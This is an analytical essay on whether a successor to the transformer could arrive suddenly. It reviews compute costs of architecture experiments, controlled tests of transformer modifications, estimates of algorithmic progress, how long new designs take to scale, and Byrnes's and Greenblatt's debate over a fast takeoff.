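The argument depends heavily on how many groups can test an idea. Suppose each group has a 1% chance per year of trying a particular idea and recognising its value. If 100 groups search independently for five years, the chance that they all miss it is 0.99^500, or 0.7%. If the test needs so much compute that only five developers can afford it, the chance rises to 0.99^25, or 78%. Groups that think alike tend to overlook the same ideas, so they are less likely to find it than the same number of independent groups.

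The premise about money is the easiest to accept. Google paid about $2.7 billion to bring back Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI adds Google Gemini co-lead as competition for AI talent intensifies* (2026). Less than two years later, he left for OpenAI. Long Yue (2026), in a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, writes that Shazeer will explore new architectures there as well as improve the transformer. The $2.7 billion also paid for his team, so it isn't the price of an architecture, but it shows that money is no obstacle to hiring people who might find one.

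### What it costs to test an idea

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates how much compute was used in the experiments that introduced each one. By these estimates, about half of the innovations took no more compute than training GPT-2 did. The table shows most of the architectural ones.

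| Innovation | Year | What it changed | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | Replaced recurrence with attention | 4.0×10^19 |
| RMSNorm | 2019 | Simplified the normalisation of signals | 1.4×10^20 |
| SwiGLU | 2020 | Added a gate to the network after attention | 5.6×10^20 |
| Rotary encoding | 2021 | Represented word positions differently | 9.6×10^19 |
| Grouped-query attention | 2023 | Shared keys and values between queries | 1.9×10^21 |
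| DeepSeekMoE | 2024 | Used many small experts | 1.2×10^23 |
| Multi-head latent attention | 2024 | Compressed stored keys and values | 1.6×10^23 |

Vaswani and colleagues tested the transformer on one machine with eight processors, so hundreds of groups could have run the same experiments. The two designs from 2024 took roughly 3,000 to 4,000 times as much compute, which few groups can afford. Across all the innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the compute required grew 2.5× a year. Training budgets grew faster, at 4.1× a year, so the largest developers can run more of these experiments each year, while groups with fixed budgets can run fewer.

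Barnett notes that his totals leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale. His list also contains only ideas that worked and developers adopted. An architecture that becomes useful only at 10^25 operations could not have appeared on the list, so we can't conclude from it that all good ideas can be tested with little compute.

### What controlled tests have found

Researchers have proposed many improvements to the transformer, but few have survived independent testing. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, rebuilt more than 40 of them in the same software. They roughly matched each model to a standard 223-million-parameter transformer in either parameter count or computation, then compared loss, performance on three language tasks, and translation quality.

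Most modifications made no meaningful difference. The ones that helped usually were minor changes, added parameters, slowed the model down, or came from people who had worked in the same software. The researchers asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the new versions, and all six who replied confirmed they were correct.

In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with newer ideas and larger models. They compared a standard transformer with 19 modified versions, each with 1.2 billion parameters and trained on 23 billion tokens. One run took about 16 hours on eight processors. Six modifications improved the average score on 12 benchmarks, six lowered it, and seven made no clear difference.

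Among 19 comparisons, a few are likely to look like improvements by chance. After correcting for this, Zhao and colleagues found only two convincing gains. The larger came from Softpick, which ignores words that would otherwise get little attention. It raised the average score from 48.3% to 49.2%. The other came from HybridNorm, which moves some of the normalisation steps, but it failed to train in all three attempts at 3 billion parameters.

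A one-point gain matters on this test because scores rise slowly. Enlarging the standard model from 1.2 to 3 billion parameters took about 2.5 times the compute and added 1.6 points. Seven of the modifications beat the larger standard model by 0.9 to 1.7 points, so some may be worth as much as a doubling of compute. But the researchers trained that larger model only once, and if that run was unlucky, all seven modifications look better than they are. At the rate of 1.6 points per 2.5-fold increase in compute, a modification worth ten times the compute would add about four points, and none came close to that.

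These studies are good evidence that nobody has overlooked a change that produces a large gain as soon as it is added to an ordinary transformer. They are weaker evidence about designs that need different training settings, because both teams kept the settings fixed. However, Narang and colleagues tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. According to Zhao and colleagues, 23 of them still performed worse than the standard transformer.

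### How much refinement has added since 2018

If large improvements to the transformer were easy to find, years of published refinements should add up to a very large gain. The experiments that estimated a combined gain of 1.57× a year from better data and models also measured the two separately, and model improvements contributed much less than data improvements.

For each year from 2019 to 2025, the researchers chose one published model recipe and one public collection of text. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model from 2025, and included changes to the training method as well as the architecture. The researchers trained models on combinations of recipes and texts, with compute budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 operations, and compared their average scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest budget, switching from the oldest recipe to the newest helped as much as using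 3.7× the compute, and switching from the oldest text to the newest helped as much as using 12×. All the recipes were transformers, so the 3.7× excludes any gain from the earlier switch from LSTMs to transformers.

The researchers warn that such small models miss gains that need scale or long texts, and may also exaggerate the value of clean data because they have little room to store useless information. The benchmarks mostly test knowledge and reasoning in English, which favours text collections selected for educational content. Different recipes, different benchmarks or more careful tuning could have changed the result considerably.

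Steven Byrnes reaches a similar estimate with a different method in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He thinks improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have probably raised efficiency less than 10×, or about 30% a year. This excludes the transformer and the later correction to how developers divide compute between parameters and data. He allows up to 3× for mixture-of-experts models, less than 1.5× for five smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and another 2× for methods they left out. The recipes in the experiments did not use mixtures of experts, and without them his estimate falls to about 3×, close to the measured 3.7×.

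Byrnes leaves out other kinds of progress, such as better data, methods for handling long texts, faster software for particular chips, and the training behind reasoning models. He also says that he isn't an expert and wrote the post quickly. One commenter objected that leading developers use dozens of techniques that Gundlach and colleagues never tested, and that one of them, the Muon optimiser, alone gives about a 2× gain. Byrnes first estimated a gain of 3–5×, then raised it to 10× after comments like this.

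The strongest evidence against Byrnes comes from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. In 2025 Amodei wrote that every leading company regularly finds gains in compute efficiency, mostly of about 1.2×, sometimes 2× and occasionally 10×. He guessed that the total was about 4× a year, which would compound to roughly 16,000× over seven years. Byrnes finds this implausible and suspects that companies count some gains twice. For example, a company might buy more chips and find that the share of their capacity it can use drops from 60% to 40%. Its engineers then restore the share to 60%. If the company calls this a 1.5× algorithmic gain and also counts the full capacity of the new chips as growth in compute, it has counted the same improvement twice.

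Amodei has seen unpublished results and Byrnes hasn't, so outsiders can't rule out large secret gains. But even Amodei describes a stream of mostly small improvements. If software improves by 4× a year, an occasional 10× gain equals about 20 months of software progress.

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge also thinks that few algorithmic changes have had a massive effect. He points out that Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has nearly the same architecture as Meta's much older and weaker Llama 2, and he attributes almost all of the difference in performance to training data. He bases this mainly on his experience in the field and doesn't offer a controlled comparison.

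The slow pace of refinement doesn't rule out a large gain from replacing the transformer. Byrnes thinks the history of language models favours the view that machine learning researchers quickly get close to the best performance their approach allows. The alternative view is that many improvements remain, and finding them all takes thousands of person-years. The view he favours doesn't cover a change of paradigm, which he expects. If he is right, researchers would also refine the new approach quickly once they found it, which would make its arrival more sudden.

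### How the transformer absorbs its rivals

Developers have often kept the transformer and added a rival architecture's best component to it. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* reports that over 60% of the frontier models released in 2025 use mixtures of experts, which recurrent networks used before the transformer existed.

Developers are now doing the same with state space models, the family that includes Mamba. These models carry forward a running summary of fixed size, which keeps the work for each new word constant but loses detail in long documents. Hybrids such as Jamba and Qwen3-Next combine this summary with attention, and according to Dubach they process text three times as fast.

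That is a gain in running speed, which doesn't mean a hybrid needs only a third of the compute to reach the same loss. It can still matter a lot for reasoning models and agents, which generate very long texts.

A sudden jump is less likely when developers can absorb a new design into the transformer gradually. If a new component works alongside attention, developers can replace a few layers, measure the result, and replace more in the next model. They don't have to wait until the new design beats the transformer at everything, so its advantage reaches users in several steps.

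Some proposals are harder to add piece by piece. *The Post-Transformer Era* describes text diffusion models, which start from random noise and refine a whole passage at once instead of writing one token after another. It also describes HOPE, a Google design in which parts of the network keep learning at different speeds while the model is in use. If such continual learning worked well, it could bring abilities that small changes to a transformer don't. So far HOPE's inventors have tested it at about 1.3 billion parameters, and HybridNorm shows that success at that size can disappear at 3 billion.

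### What the search could have missed

Small tests of new architectures can be misleading. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), Tay, Dehghani and colleagues trained ten architectures at sizes from 15 million to 40 billion parameters and found that the best design depended on the scale. Several matched or beat the standard transformer when small but fell behind as they grew. The standard transformer improved most with scale, though it was often not the best at a given size.

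Most of these small tests therefore made the new designs look too good, which fits the argument that good alternatives are scarce. But small tests could also lead researchers to reject a design that overtakes the transformer only at large scale.

Comparing architectures by loss can also mislead. Zhao and colleagues tested sigmoid attention, in which the weights on earlier words no longer have to add up to one. Its loss was only 2.4% higher than the standard transformer's, but its benchmark score was 16 points lower. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that transformers and Mamba models with equal loss performed about equally well, but evidently this doesn't hold for every design. In principle, an architecture could also have ordinary loss but unusually good performance, and a search based on loss would miss it.

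Another objection is that existing hardware and software favour the transformer. The computer scientist Sara Hooker coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea succeeds because it suits the available machines and programs, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. *The Post-Transformer Era* counts the transformer as an example because its training can run in parallel. Engineers have since spent years making chips and software run it faster.

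Software already distorts comparisons between architectures. In tests by Narang and colleagues, one memory design should have needed only slightly more arithmetic than the standard transformer, but it used vastly more because their software handled it inefficiently. Zhao and colleagues tested only a simplified version of another design, HyperConnections, because their shared code didn't support the full version. The simplified version lowered scores, whereas the design's inventors had reported benefits in a far larger model.

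In data from Tay and colleagues, the large Universal Transformer needed a fifth less arithmetic per pass than the large standard transformer, but completed only 1.6 training steps a second compared with 3.6. It therefore did about 2.8 times less arithmetic per second. A penalty of that size would hide a 2× saving in arithmetic, but a 10× saving would still leave the new design 3.6 times faster, and people would notice. The hardware lottery can only explain why a very large gain stays hidden if the design runs far worse than this on current chips, or if nobody writes the software needed to try it.

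Researchers may also be looking in too few places. Llion Jones, another of the transformer's inventors, says that the concentration on one architecture has left the field in a "local minimum", where every small change makes things worse although something much better exists further away. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, complains that scaling led everyone to do the same thing, until there were "more companies than ideas". *The Post-Transformer Era* quotes both and describes several alternatives, so the search hasn't stopped. But if most researchers start from the transformer, there are far fewer independent searches than researchers.

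In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus quotes OpenAI's chief executive as betting that there is a new architecture to find that would bring as big a gain as transformers did over LSTMs. Altman did not claim to have found it. He also calls betting against the scaling of language models "quite misguided", according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*.

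The size of the gain Altman expects is unclear, because estimates of the transformer's gain differ so much. At a rate of 12× a year, the 7.2× gain that Ho and colleagues estimate equals nine and a half months of progress, while the 77× gain that Gundlach and colleagues estimate for 2017 compute levels equals about 21 months. Altman knows what one of the best-funded developers is trying, but he also raises money on the promise of future breakthroughs, so his bet is weak evidence that such an architecture exists.

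### Whether AI can reopen the search

Altman also said that AI models are now clever enough to help find the new architecture. If so, a failed search by humans would be weaker evidence that there is nothing left to find. Automated search isn't new, though, and its early results were modest.

The Evolved Transformer of 2019 came from a program that started with the original transformer, then repeatedly altered architectures and kept the best ones. In tests by Tay and colleagues, the smallest version had a slightly lower loss than a standard transformer, 2.45 compared with 2.47. The largest had a higher loss, 1.55 compared with 1.49, although it used about 12% more arithmetic per pass. Its smaller number of parameters may explain part of the gap. Judging designs by small tests leads to the same mistakes whether a program or a person does it, and a program that starts from the transformer may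 never find a very different design.

A later automated search produced Primer, which used a simpler activation function than most current transformers. Zhao and colleagues tested this function at 1.2 billion parameters and measured a gain of half a point, which was too small to be statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

More recent systems use language models to write and improve programs. One of them, Google's AlphaEvolve, sped up part of Gemini by 23%, which cut the model's training time by 1%, according to Dubach. A 1% saving is valuable to a company that spends billions on computing, but at 12× growth a year it equals about a day and a half of progress. AlphaEvolve also achieved it by making an existing design run faster, so the result is little evidence about whether AI can invent a better design.

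Current language models can read the literature and propose designs unlike the transformer, which older search programs could not do, but they still have to test their proposals. The largest training runs use roughly 10^26 operations. With that much compute, these models could repeat all the experiments in the original transformer paper about 2.5 million times, but the experiments behind multi-head latent attention only about 640 times. They can search ideas that take little compute to test far more thoroughly than people have, but ideas that show their value only in large models will still take so much compute that few can be tested.

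AI could help most with promising designs that people dropped because they ran slowly or needed unusual training settings. Testing each one fairly takes months of skilled engineering, which few researchers want to spend on an architecture that has already performed worse than the transformer. AlphaEvolve's speedup suggests that AI can already do some of this work. If AI makes the work inexpensive, researchers will be able to tell whether a design is better without years of human engineering.

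## How quickly a new architecture can be brought to full scale

A design that beats the transformer in small experiments still has to work in a model thousands of times larger before it affects the frontier. If scaling up takes five years, the time between the transformer paper and ChatGPT, the gain will be hard to distinguish from ordinary progress. If it takes less than a year, most of the gain could arrive in a single release.

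### From a small test to a finished model

The first tests of a new architecture need little compute by the standards of a large developer. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) introduces a recurrent design called KronLSTM and compares it with four rivals, using models of up to 1.5 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. By the 6ND rule, training one of the largest models takes about 9×10^20 operations. Data in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* imply that DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 55 days at about 6×10^22 operations a day. At that pace, DeepSeek could have trained a KronLSTM model of that size in just over 20 minutes.

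If the small models do well, developers train a series of larger ones, known as a scaling ladder, and extend the curve of their results to predict performance at full size. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) did this for hybrids of ordinary attention and linear attention, which keeps a summary of fixed size instead of comparing each word with all earlier ones. The hybrids had consistently lower loss than a pure transformer for the same compute. Seven linear layers for every ordinary one worked well at high compute budgets, so the paper's larger model uses that ratio, while the smaller one uses four to one.

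A ladder reveals only the problems that its tests measure. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) compared seven architectures whose loss curves nearly coincided. After training on little data, they differed widely in how well they predicted long texts, but the gaps shrank with more training. A developer who looked only at loss would have missed these gaps, and one who tested long texts too early might have dropped a design that was catching up.

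The Chinese developer MiniMax found a serious weakness in its hybrid models only after scaling them up. Haohai Sun (2025), who led the company's pretraining, explains in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* why it returned to ordinary attention after building a large hybrid. Sun writes that small hybrids had matched ordinary transformers on the standard benchmarks, but that larger ones were clearly worse at reasoning that connects several pieces of information. MiniMax devised small tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up, but Sun didn't know whether those tests would still predict performance in even bigger models. Harder tasks also need far more experimental compute to give a statistically clear answer.

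Tuning a new architecture takes time because it has no proven settings to start from. In the Dwarkesh Podcast experiments on model recipes from 2019 to 2025, the researchers could use published learning rates for the newest recipe, OLMo 2. For the others, they had to test rates at several model sizes to find how the best rate changed with size. Larger runs bring new problems, such as error signals that explode or vanish and chips that run out of memory. According to Sun, the best design can also depend on the data and optimiser, so an experiment on last month's data might give the opposite result on today's.

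Engineers must also write code that runs the design efficiently. Kimi Delta Attention, a form of linear attention from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, stores its summary of the text as a table of numbers. For each new word, the model looks up the value stored under that word's key and adds only the difference from the new value, while older information fades. One step in the original calculation produced numbers too large for the low-precision arithmetic that chips do fastest, so Moonshot's earlier model used a slow workaround. According to community research notes on *Kimi K3*, the company's 2026 model, rewriting this calculation increased hardware utilization about tenfold.

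The full pretraining run may then take only about two months, but problems can still appear afterwards. MiniMax ran into serious precision errors when it applied reinforcement learning to *MiniMax-M1*, a reasoning model based on its 456-billion-parameter hybrid. A finished model also has to work with the software that serves it to customers. Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* points out that some linear attention software could not reuse earlier calculations when many requests shared the same text, and this reuse matters a lot for coding agents.

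Developers may not be able to skip pretraining by converting an existing model to a new architecture. MiniMax tried to retrain a transformer so that some of its attention covered only nearby words, but performance fell as texts grew longer. Sun's team found that important attention patterns had formed early in pretraining and that later training could hardly change them. If this is true of other designs, developers have to wait for the next full pretraining run to adopt a new architecture.

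### How long earlier designs took

| Stage | Transformer | Mixture of experts | Kimi Delta Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early published test | June 2017 | January 2017, in a recurrent network | 2025 |
| Large language model | GPT-3, May 2020 | GLaM, December 2021 | Kimi K3, July 2026 |
| Wide use | ChatGPT, late 2022 | Over 60% of frontier models released in 2025 | Not yet |

The largest model in the original transformer paper took about 2.3×10^19 operations to train. GPT-3 took 3.1×10^23, over 13,000 times as many, less than three years later. At the usual growth of 4.1× a year, that increase would have taken almost seven years. OpenAI reached that scale sooner by raising its spending much faster than the rest of the field.

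Mixtures of experts spread more slowly. Google had built GLaM, a large language model of this kind, by December 2021, almost five years after the recurrent version, but never released it. Mistral's Mixtral followed in December 2023 and DeepSeek-V2 in May 2024. Difficult engineering probably explains part of the delay. The experts sit on different chips, so the system has to send each token to the right experts without overloading some chips and leaving others idle. Moonshot was still writing new software for this in 2026, according to CodePointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*.

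Kimi Delta Attention went from a published 48-billion-parameter model to one with 2.8 trillion parameters in at most about a year and a half. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) presents it as one of two architectural changes in the larger model. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) counts 69 layers in that model that use the new attention and 24 that still use a form of full attention, almost the same proportion as in the smaller model.

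The gain was also modest. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports Moonshot's claim that training became about 2.5 times as efficient as for the previous model. That gain includes the effects of a sparser mixture of experts and better data, as well as the two architectural changes. Even if all of it came from architecture, it would equal only four or five months of progress at 12× a year.

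Other developers still had to test the design themselves. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) compared it with an older kind of linear attention in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters. The new design lowered loss by about 0.02 and raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 percentage points, so the developers used it in their 80-billion-parameter model.

### What existing clusters change

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that a new approach could spread faster than the transformer did, because most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, which developers have already done. He is right about the hardware. At the pace of its V3 training run, DeepSeek could repeat GPT-3's pretraining in about five days, and by Epoch AI's rough estimates, xAI's Grok 4 took about 150 times as much compute as V3.

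The transformer's progress depended on new training methods as well as hardware. Almost half of the five years came after GPT-3, and OpenAI spent part of that time learning to train models to follow instructions. It introduced InstructGPT, a model trained this way, in January 2022. A new architecture that still predicts text could probably reuse those methods, but a new paradigm that learns in a different way might need its own, which would have to be developed even if chips were plentiful.

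The risk of failure also slows adoption. When MiniMax abandoned its hybrid, Scholak (2025) worried in *Trouble in LA LA Land* that his own team might be about to waste a lot of compute on similar designs. Alexander thinks frontier developers won't risk new paradigms while language models keep improving with scale.

The risk matters less if the expected gain is large. Suppose a failed run sets a developer back two months, while a success brings the whole gain at once. At 12× growth a year, a 10× gain is worth about 11 months of growth, so the gamble gains time on average if the chance of success is above about 15%. For a 1.2× gain, worth less than a month, the chance would have to be above about 70%. The calculation leaves out financial cost and assumes that the developer discovers the failure by the end of the run, which MiniMax's experience makes doubtful. Still, it suggests that developers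 would gamble on a design with very good results from a ladder, even though they ignore most small improvements.

Developers can also return to an idea after it fails. By May 2026, about seven months after explaining its retreat, MiniMax was preparing a model with a new form of sparse attention, according to VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism*. In sparse attention, each word is compared with only some of the earlier ones.

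On this evidence, a design that fits into a transformer could plausibly go from convincing small tests to a frontier release in about a year. A huge gain would justify moving more people and chips to the project, but finishing in less than six months would still be very fast. The full run alone takes about two months, and the ladder, the chip code and the later training also take time. A design that needs new training methods could easily take several years.

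### Why a gradual climb can look like a step

Suppose a developer spends a year scaling up a new design, and its best internal model gains one point a month on Epoch AI's capabilities index. If the developer releases nothing until the end of the year, the public sees a 12-point jump, while the developer has seen 12 small improvements and may have predicted the last one from its scaling ladder.

Frequent releases by competing developers usually keep these steps small. Epoch AI counts 17 models that took the lead on the index between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, seven weeks of progress is about two points. Before February 2024, GPT-4 had led for almost a year. But if only one developer has a new architecture, its rivals' releases won't spread the gain over smaller steps, because they won't use that architecture.

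Release dates can lag months behind companies' internal progress. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024, three days after o1 took the lead on the index, but did not release it until April 2025. Globaia reports that METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic found a higher capability trend than the company's published figure, mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models.

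### The first reasoning models

The best recent comparison is OpenAI's release of reasoning models in September 2024, although it changed training and the time spent on each answer, not the architecture. This training could start from an existing language model, so most of the delays described above did not apply. A new architecture that required pretraining from scratch would probably take longer to produce a comparable gain in capability.

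The record on the capabilities index rose from 130.0, set by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, to about 136 in September, 84 days later. Before April 2024 the record had been growing by 8.3 points a year. That rate would have added 1.9 points in 84 days, and the remaining 4.1 points equal about six months of progress at the same rate. The later rate of 15.5 points a year would have added 3.6 points, and the remaining 2.4 equal just under two months of progress.

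The earlier rate is better for judging whether reasoning models broke the existing trend, because the later rate already includes their effect. By December, when OpenAI released the full o1, the record had reached 142.3. That was about a year ahead of the earlier trend, or about three and a half months ahead at the later rate. Much of the advance therefore came in two steps, three months apart.

The data don't allow precise estimates. Epoch AI gives an interval of 130.8 to 138.0 for o1-mini, the stronger of the two September models, so the step might have been anywhere from one point to eight. The same table lists Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro at 132.3 and dates it to May 2024. Measured from that model, the September step was only about two months ahead at the earlier rate of progress, and not ahead at all at the later rate. Epoch AI's more recent list of leaders has Claude 3.5 Sonnet in first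 place until September, which supports the larger estimate.

Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, but its method may explain the gap. It fitted two straight lines that had to meet, so they could not show a sudden jump. If scores jump in September and then rise faster, the best-fitting lines will meet earlier. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) allowed separate lines for reasoning and other models. On three of four measures, it found a one-off jump followed by progress two to three times as fast. The fourth, a set of unusual programming problems with only five attempts each, showed no acceleration.

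In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Ho and Berg (2025) estimated how much more pretraining compute would have produced the same improvement as reasoning training. Using a curve fitted to compute and benchmark scores for OpenAI's earlier models, they calculated that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much compute to match o1 on a test of difficult science questions. Across the models and benchmarks they studied, the gain was equivalent to around 10× the pretraining compute, ranging from 1× to 100×, although reasoning training probably added less than 20% to training compute.

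That equals about 11 months of growth at 12× a year, close to o1's lead over the earlier trend by December. The range is wide, so the agreement may be partly luck. Based on a comparison of Claude models, Ho and Berg attribute about half of the gain to longer answers. With extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 10 to 20 times as much text, so users paid for part of the improvement every time they ran the model. A more efficient architecture could bring the same gain without that cost. It might also help with a wider range of tasks, since reasoning helped most in mathematics and programming and did almost nothing on about a tenth of the benchmarks.

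## The case for a far more efficient successor to today's models

Steven Byrnes expects a much bigger jump than reasoning models brought. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that a small group will take a new kind of AI from obscurity to superintelligence in two years or less. He defines superintelligence as AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field.

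His argument has four premises. The human cortex shows that a powerful and fairly simple learning algorithm exists. Language models lack it, and no amount of extra training or software will make up for that. An AI that had it would need very little compute. And once such an AI did anything impressive, reaching superintelligence would take only 0 to 30 more person-years of research.

Byrnes is predicting a new paradigm, because the AI would differ from language models in how it learns as well as in its design. In 2025 he guessed that it was 5 to 25 years away, but stressed that nobody knows.

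The jump Byrnes expects doesn't require AI to improve itself. He explains this with an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who treats the speed of AI progress as the effort put into it divided by its difficulty. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of the near future, also predicts a fast takeoff, but one in which progress keeps getting harder and AIs that do research add effort even faster. Byrnes expects progress to become easy once people find the right algorithm, so the same few researchers could make rapid progress without help from AI. Self-improvement might then shorten the last part of an already short period.

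### What the cortex shows

The cortex, the outer layer of the brain, has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. Byrnes regards it as more or less one learning algorithm that starts with random connections. People with this same brain design invented farming, science and rockets, although evolution had not prepared it for any of them. The design also has to fit into a small genome, and evolution had little time to change it after the human and chimpanzee lineages split.

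Nobody knows how this algorithm works. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories, and Byrnes notes that simulations based on them are only toy models. A complete theory would let programmers build a simulation that could do what people do, so he concludes that the most important ideas are still missing.

The brain proves that some physical system can learn this well, but it is weaker evidence that its method is unlike anything in current AI. One commenter on the post cites Beren Millidge, who knows both neuroscience and machine learning and thinks today's models have already "cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The commenter adds that several rival designs match transformers without clearly beating them, which suggests that they all share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. Another commenter replied that the shared bottleneck could be the whole approach, which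 is what Byrnes believes.

A commenter who has modelled the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, thinks the cortex does much the same thing as a transformer and that language models lack equivalents of the brain's other parts. If so, developers could add the missing parts to existing models one at a time, which would make a large jump less likely. Byrnes answers that those parts are either useless to language models or already familiar to their developers.

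Even a simple algorithm can take a long time to develop. In the most detailed comment replying to Byrnes, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, points out that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet it took many years of research to get from the first language models to today's. He also thinks the brain looks far more complicated than a language model.

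### Whether language models have a limit

Byrnes's example of what current AI can't do is to write a business plan, found a company, and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without any human help. He thinks language models will never be able to do projects like this, but he says he won't defend that belief in the post. His argument depends on it, because if language models reach superintelligence first, a better paradigm would arrive too late to matter.

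Byrnes thinks the limit comes from language models learning mainly by imitating human text, which gives them impressive abilities quickly but makes it hard to go far beyond what people already know. Children who grow up without a grammatical language can invent one together, as deaf children in Nicaragua did with sign language. Byrnes says a language model trained on text without grammar would never do that.

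Results from 2026 rule out the cruder versions of this premise. The steep rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3 shows that models can work out unfamiliar rules. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) estimates that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeds at least half the time on 16-hour tasks. In October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presented 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many include computer-checked proofs, but OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors.

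Byrnes no longer says that language models will plateau, since they clearly keep improving at many things. His narrower claim is that they can't spend months or years inventing concepts and building further concepts on them, because that would require them to keep storing sound new knowledge in their parameters. He argued that the models' earlier mathematical results were each a small step from existing knowledge, because mathematicians who knew the background could understand them quickly, whereas people built modern number theory from nothing over centuries.

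The 2026 results don't contradict the narrower claim, mainly because they don't test it. A six-month project takes one person about 1,000 working hours, roughly six doublings from 16 hours. At METR's long-run rate of one doubling every seven months, models would reach that length in about three and a half years, or sooner if the pace has picked up. Byrnes's premise will look wrong if models then complete such projects, and much stronger if progress stops at tasks of a few days or weeks.

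Greenblatt isn't sure that language models are enough either. Assuming that human-level AI arrives before 2035, he gives about a 65% chance that language models were the main route to fully automated AI research. He gives perhaps a 30% chance that people reach superintelligence mostly by scaling language models. He disagrees with Byrnes mainly about what would happen after a change of paradigm.

Language models might also find the new paradigm themselves. Byrnes expects them to help only as tools, much as search engines and programming libraries do. He says a larger role would matter little to him, because his concern is the period after the discovery, whoever makes it.

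### Training on a single graphics card

Byrnes guesses that an AI as capable and as fast as a person could run on one consumer gaming card, and could be trained from scratch on the same card. He bases this on his views about which computations the brain performs, and leaves his defence of them to another post. He also predicts that the new AI will need 1,000 times less training compute than language models used in 2022. Training GPT-4 took about 2×10^25 operations, and a thousandth of that is about 2×10^22.

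These figures are roughly consistent. Byrnes thinks that training on a single gaming card might take many months, and that researchers would more likely use something like ten H100s, the data-centre chips that many developers bought in 2023 and 2024. He expects training to take a couple of weeks. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, so ten of them would need 23 days to perform 2×10^22 operations at full speed, or about two months at a more realistic 40% of full speed.

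Another estimate in the comments puts the computation in a human lifetime at around 3×10^23 operations, 15 times his figure. That much compute cost about $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 by 2030, which would still be very cheap by the standards of frontier AI. A different commenter doubts that a few chips could be enough, because the brain's strength is its dense long-distance connections, and current chips are much better at arithmetic than at moving information.

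If the new AI only matched a language model trained with 10^26 operations, its compute-equivalent gain would be 5,000×, or 3.4 years of progress at 12× a year. But Byrnes thinks no amount of compute would bring a language model to the new AI's level. If he is right, the jump has no compute-equivalent gain and can't be expressed as years of progress at the old rate.

Greenblatt thinks the first useful version would need far more compute than Byrnes expects. He imagines an AI that matches top human experts but takes 1,000 times the compute of a human lifetime. By the estimate above, that is 3×10^26 operations, about the scale of the largest training runs, so a rich developer would build it first. He expects someone with a big cluster to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

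In Greenblatt's scenario, the algorithm then has to become 1,000 times more efficient before it matches the brain. At the usual estimate of 3× a year for software, this would take more than six years. To do it in two years, the algorithm would have to improve 32× a year.

Byrnes expects most of this work to happen while the paradigm is still obscure. He asks why anyone would sit through a year-long training run when a few months of engineering could make the same run much faster. This is reasonable if researchers have small budgets. But developers now have huge clusters, and they would have strong reason to use an inefficient version straight away if it did something valuable on one of them.

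### Why a worse version might come first

Greenblatt's objection follows a more general argument by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who debated takeoff speeds with Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2021. Christiano argued that before people build a very good version of a technology, they normally build a somewhat worse one and use it if it is profitable. Extremely powerful AI would then arrive in a world that slightly weaker AI had already transformed. A common way to state this forecast is that world output will double over some four-year period, growing about 19% a year, before it first doubles in a single year.

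Yudkowsky expected AI to have little economic effect before it became overwhelmingly powerful, and he thought a small group would probably build it. Greenblatt regards the enormous investment in AI since then as evidence for Christiano's view over Yudkowsky's, but only by a factor of about two. By that estimate, someone who gave Yudkowsky's view a 50% chance should lower it to 33%, and someone who gave it 90% should lower it to 82%. The investment is even weaker evidence against Byrnes, who wrote after much of it had happened and expects language models to keep spreading until something else overtakes them.

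Byrnes accepts that worse versions of the new AI will exist, but he thinks nobody will care about them because language models have set the standard so high. He expects the new AI to earn little money and attract little attention until it can do something language models can't. He compares its position just before takeoff to that of probabilistic programming today, a branch of AI that has enthusiastic supporters and a few commercial uses but is ignored by most people.

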